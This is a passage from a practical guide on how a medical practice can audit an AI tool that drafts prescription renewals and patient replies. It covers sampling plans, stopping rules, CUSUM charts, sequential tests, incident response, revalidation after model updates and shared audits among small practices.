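Auditors need training first. Headway's auditors had to match expert answers on at least 90% of items in a set of training notes. For the safety review of Penda's tool, Agweyu and colleagues gave 30 doctors a half-day workshop and had them score 30 calibration records. They handed out the real cases in batches of 30 and limited the number of batches per reviewer to prevent fatigue. The five clinicians in the example could all score the same 15 old cases and discuss where their scores differed, a one-time task that would take about 12 hours in total.

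Headway later showed its auditors an AI's verdict on each item before they decided. This saved 43 seconds a note, which would be about 43 minutes a month for the example practice, too little to justify the risk to accuracy. Auditors' pass rates shifted by up to 35% in either direction, and because nobody independently checked the notes, it is unclear whether the auditors became more accurate.

A bigger risk is that the audits don't get done. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians to rate 20 notes each and sent regular reminders, but received only 356 of the 620 ratings. If the example practice completed the same share, it would audit about 34 cases a month instead of 60. The practice should therefore schedule the audit hours and have one named person report the number of audits completed each month.

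### A stopping rule for 60 cases

Before the first audit, the practice decides how many serious errors in the sample of 60 will trigger action. It expects a serious error rate of about 2%, the middle of the 1% to 3% planning range, so a month's sample would contain 1.2 serious errors on average. The table shows how often different thresholds would trigger action, assuming that auditors recognise every serious error.

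| Act if the sample contains | True rate 2% (false alarm) | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more in 60 | 12% | 58% | 95% |
| 4 or more in 60 | 3% | 35% | 86% |
| 5 or more in 60 | 0.7% | 18% | 73% |
| 8 or more in 180 (three months) | 3% | 68% | over 99% |

The practice chooses four or more in 60. This rule rarely raises a false alarm and usually catches a tool that has become dangerous, but it is slow to detect a moderate deterioration. If the true rate rose to 5%, the alarm would take almost three months on average, and the tool would make about 140 serious errors in that time. Clinicians would stop only some of them, so the riskiest kinds of recommendation stay under full review.

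The rule is weaker still when auditors miss errors. If they catch 60% of serious errors, a true rate of 5% appears as 3%, and the chance of an alarm in any month drops from 35% to 11%. Auditing 34 cases instead of 60 also weakens the rule, which would then detect a true rate of 10% in only 45% of months, even if auditors caught every serious error.

After an alarm, the practice goes back to reviewing every kind of recommendation before release. It then needs a larger sample to decide whether to relax review again. A second sample of 60 would be a poor test, because a tool with a 5% error rate would pass it 65% of the time. If the practice audits 120 new cases and relaxes review only if it finds four or fewer serious errors, a tool with a 5% rate passes 28% of the time and one with a 2% rate passes 91% of the time. The larger audit takes another 20 hours.

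### Pooling months and looking repeatedly

Pooling three months raises the chance of detecting a 5% error rate from 35% to 68%, with the same 3% risk of a false alarm. But the practice gets this result only after 3,000 recommendations. Applying the monthly rule three times gives a 73% chance of at least one alarm at that error rate, but raises the risk of a false alarm over the three months to 9%.

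Each monthly sample is another chance for a false alarm, so a tool with a steady 2% error rate has about a one in three chance of triggering the monthly rule at least once in a year. Each false alarm adds 20 hours of audits plus the time to read every routine reply, and after two of them the clinicians may start to ignore the rule.

Repeatedly testing a growing total is worse. If the practice adds each new case to all the earlier ones and runs an ordinary significance test every time, planning to stop as soon as the result is significant, it is certain to get a false alarm eventually, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The monthly rule doesn't have this problem within a month. The practice can act as soon as it finds the fourth error, even in the second week, because the month's total would have reached four anyway.

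### Control charts

The monthly rule also uses only the current month's results. A tool with three serious errors in every sample of 60 would never trigger it, although an observed rate of 5% month after month is clearly a problem. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, combines evidence across months.

One type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, needs only pencil and paper. The practice starts at zero. Each month, it adds that month's serious errors to the total, subtracts two and resets any negative result to zero. It acts when the total reaches three. Two is the right number to subtract here because it lies between the 1.2 errors expected at a 2% rate and the three expected at 5%. Three months with three errors each give totals of one, two and three, so the practice acts in the third month.

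| True serious error rate | Average months to alarm, four-in-60 rule | Average months to alarm, CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarm) | 31 | 70 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The chart more than halves the number of false alarms and delays a real alarm by only a couple of weeks, so a practice that can maintain it should prefer it. *AIM-CU* (2025), a software tool for monitoring medical AI, calculates the settings for such a chart from the false-alarm rate the user will accept. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM charts to AI that reads medical images.

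Errors on a simple chart may rise even though the tool has not changed, for example if flu season brings more complicated patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points to risk-adjusted charts, which compare results with those expected for that month's mix of patients. A practice with one or two errors a month has too little data to make that adjustment well. It can instead read the cases behind an alarm to see whether they were unusually hard, but it should restrict the tool while it does so.

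### Tests that stay valid at every look

Some statistical tests allow the practice to look after every case without increasing the false-alarm rate beyond a fixed limit. Zhou and colleagues explain them as a series of bets against the AI. The practice starts with an imaginary dollar. It multiplies its money by 2.5 whenever an audited recommendation contains a serious error, and by about 0.97 whenever one does not. These numbers are the ratios of the probabilities at a 5% error rate to those at 2%:

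error: 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5

no error: 0.95 / 0.98 ≈ 0.97

If the true rate is 2%, the bet is fair, so the practice will have one dollar on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20, however often it checks the total. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the rate is above 2%.

A month with three errors in 60 cases turns one dollar into about $2.66. Three such months give $18.73, just short of the target, and a fourth brings the total to almost $50. At a true error rate of 5%, the test needs about 200 cases on average to reach the target, which takes between three and four months. That is slower than the monthly rule, but the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5% for as long as the test runs, while under the monthly rule it reaches a third within a year.

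This simple version reacts slowly if a good tool gets worse. Six months with one error each would shrink the dollar to less than half a cent, and the practice would then have to multiply its money almost 5,000-fold to reach 20 dollars. Zhou and colleagues tested one solution, which divides the first dollar among many possible starting dates so that some of it is still unspent when the tool gets worse.

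The test also stays valid if the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results, which is called an adaptive audit. Zhou and colleagues tried this on software that reads clinical notes for facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or substance use. People had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 answers. The software's answers matched theirs 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories. An automated auditor, which was not told which categories were weak, learned to sample more from them. It needed fewer cases than methods with a fixed sampling plan to show that agreement fell below 83% in some group.

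An average can hide a very weak category, so a practice can use its ten extra audits each month to look for one. It might start with renewals for patients with kidney disease and move on if it finds nothing. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, less flexible methods often passed a system that had a real weakness. The statistical guarantee is less useful for these audits, because serious errors are rare and ten cases are few. These targeted cases stay out of the count of 60, and finding nothing in them is only weak reassurance.

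### What follows a serious error

A tool with a 2% error rate will usually have one or two serious errors in a sample of 60, so one error is not a reason to shut it down. But each error in the sample stands for about 17 among the month's 1,000 recommendations. Suppose an audit in the third week finds the lisinopril renewal. The practice takes six steps:

1. **Protect the patient.** A clinician phones her that day, pauses the tablets, arranges an urgent blood test and tells her what went wrong.
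2. **Search for similar cases.** Staff list every patient on a drug that needs blood tests whose file has a hospital letter newer than the latest result in the laboratory table. If there are 45, checking them at ten minutes each takes 7.5 hours, and the practice should do it that week.
3. **Find the cause.** The practice saves the recommendation, the information that the system used, and the model version. Here the cause is that the system cannot read scanned letters.
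4. **Restrict the tool.** The practice stops the AI from recommending renewals of these drugs but lets it continue with antihistamines. If the tool also warns about drug interactions, somebody has to take over that job first.
5. **Report it.** The vendor gets a description without the patient's name, because other practices probably have the same problem. In the US, a doctor's office can also report a suspected fault in a medical device to the FDA's MedWatch programme.
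6. **Retest before resuming.** The practice runs 60 test renewals with an abnormal result in a scanned letter. If the corrected system escalates all 60, the upper limit on its failure rate for such cases is still about 5%, so clinicians continue to open the letters.

The cause of an error is easier to find if the software records its intermediate steps. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, give an example from Hyperscribe, an AI scribe. It is made by Canvas Medical, where several of them work. A clinician complained that the scribe had recorded psychiatric problems of the patient's father as the patient's own. The engineers used the logs to trace the error to the step that turns the conversation into instructions, where the prompt was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt and changed the speech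 recognition service, and only two more complaints of this kind followed. An audit of notes from visits where relatives were discussed would have been better evidence that the changes worked than a drop in complaints.

The practice needs these steps as well as the alarm rule and the monthly meeting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, combines regular reviews with extra ones after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. In the example practice, any clinician can stop one kind of recommendation immediately, and the lead clinician decides within a day whether to keep it stopped.

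### Why a new version restarts validation

After a year, the practice will have audited 720 recommendations. If the vendor then replaces the model, those audits describe a model the practice no longer uses. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a test of AI in lung medicine, advises institutions to evaluate the exact model version and settings they will use, and to repeat the validation after updates.

Shah and colleagues showed how large the effect of a new model can be when they tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same cases. The first four, which differed in prompts, data formats and similar details, had median scores between 83% and 84%. When the company switched to newer models, the median rose to 95%. Most updates are probably improvements, but an average can rise while one important kind of case gets worse, and a practice can find that out only by checking.

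The prompt can affect results as much as the choice of model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI scribes in which changing only the instructions to an AI judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%.

When the example practice switches to a new model, it resets its CUSUM chart to zero and puts every renewal and symptom reply under full review again. It also audits 150 random cases in the first month instead of 60. The larger audit takes 25 hours and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error if the serious error rate is 2%. For a small change to a prompt, the usual 60 cases may be enough if the practice audits them in the first two weeks.

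A practice cannot simply combine its review samples if the AI changes between them. The protocol for a Chinese trial, *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, has two experts review a random 20% of an AI's answers to heart patients every week, and the team uses the errors to update the system weekly. This corrects mistakes quickly, but each week's sample comes from a slightly different system. A small practice does better with a vendor that changes its product a few times a year and announces each change.

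### A fixed set of test cases

Vendors don't always announce changes, and sometimes they don't know that a supplier has made one. To detect these changes, the practice invents 50 cases with agreed answers and runs them through the tool every week. One describes a patient on lisinopril with a high potassium result in a scanned letter. The practice adds a new case after every serious error to notice if an old fault returns.

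If the tool normally passes all 50 test cases and an update breaks 5% of cases like them, the chance that at least one test case fails is 92%. If the update breaks only 2%, the chance is 64%. An LLM can answer the same question differently on different days, so the practice should run each case several times at the start to learn which answers vary without an update. After that, a failure prompts a second run and a call to the vendor.

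Writing the cases takes more effort than running them. Shah and colleagues had clinicians write marking criteria for 823 cases, which took 919 hours including training. The median case took about 18 minutes, so one clinician could prepare 50 in about 15 hours. Testing one version of Hyperscribe on all 823 cases, ten times each, cost about $3,600, or roughly 44 cents per note. A weekly run of 50 cases would cost about $22.

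The practice should not give the cases to the vendor. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, because a developer can correct the tool's errors on those cases and leave similar errors elsewhere. The same 50 cases also can't show how the tool performs with new kinds of patients or a changed workflow. Some of Hyperscribe's worst usability problems, such as clinicians being unable to stop a paused recording, never showed up in its test scores. The practice therefore continues the monthly random sample even when the tool passes all 50 cases.

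### Practices too small for this

Published costs suggest that many practices will struggle to afford a full protocol. Shah and colleagues paid about $29.50 for 18 minutes of clinician work, or roughly $100 an hour. At that rate, the 15.5 hours of auditing cost $1,550 a month, or $1.55 per recommendation, and a US physician's time is often worth more. Larger institutions also find auditing hard. Scientific American reports that Stanford needed 115 hours over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for adopting medical AI, puts the cost of testing an imaging system at about 25 Canadian dollars per case. Radiologists' time makes up 84% of that, so cheaper computing would save little.

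A doctor working alone with 100 recommendations a month would have to audit 60% of them to reach a sample of 60. Ten such practices could instead audit 15 each a month and share the results. Together they would have 150 cases, as many as the example practice audits after a new model arrives, and each doctor would spend two and a half hours. They could also audit one another's cases, since a solo doctor has no colleague to do this.

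The practices must use the same version of the tool, the same scoring form and the same definition of a serious error. They also need a legal agreement about patient data, or a reliable way to remove names. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations, and that solving the privacy and technical problems will require many parties to cooperate. An existing group, such as a local physicians' network, is probably the easiest place to start.

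Shared results can hide a problem in one practice. If nine practices have a serious error rate of 1% and the tenth has a rate of 20% because its letters arrive as scans, the average is only 2.9%. Each practice therefore also has to look at its own 15 cases. Those cases would include at least one serious error 96% of the time at a rate of 20%, but only about half the time at 5%. For the same reason, a practice should be careful about copying another's settings. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) concludes that hospitals cannot directly adopt thresholds set at a single other site.

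The other option is to have the vendor do more of the work. The American Medical Association's guide advises physicians to ask who is responsible for monitoring the tool, how the vendor will announce updates, whether the practice can review and approve them, and what happens after a safety problem. A practice should also ask for raw counts. A useful answer would be "five serious errors in 1,000 randomly chosen outpatient cases, judged by outside physicians, for the version you will use", which implies a rate between 0.2% and 1.2%. An answer of "99% accurate" is not useful because it omits the number of cases, how they were chosen, how serious the errors were, who judged them, and which version was tested.

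With good vendor data, a small practice could skip most of the work of estimating the average error rate. It would still have to test the connections unique to it, such as its scanned letters, its laboratories and its way of recording allergies. Twenty or thirty test cases for those connections would take a few hours. If the vendor won't provide the counts and no other practice will share audits, the doctor can still use the tool for recommendations that are quick to check in full, and keep the old method for blood thinners.
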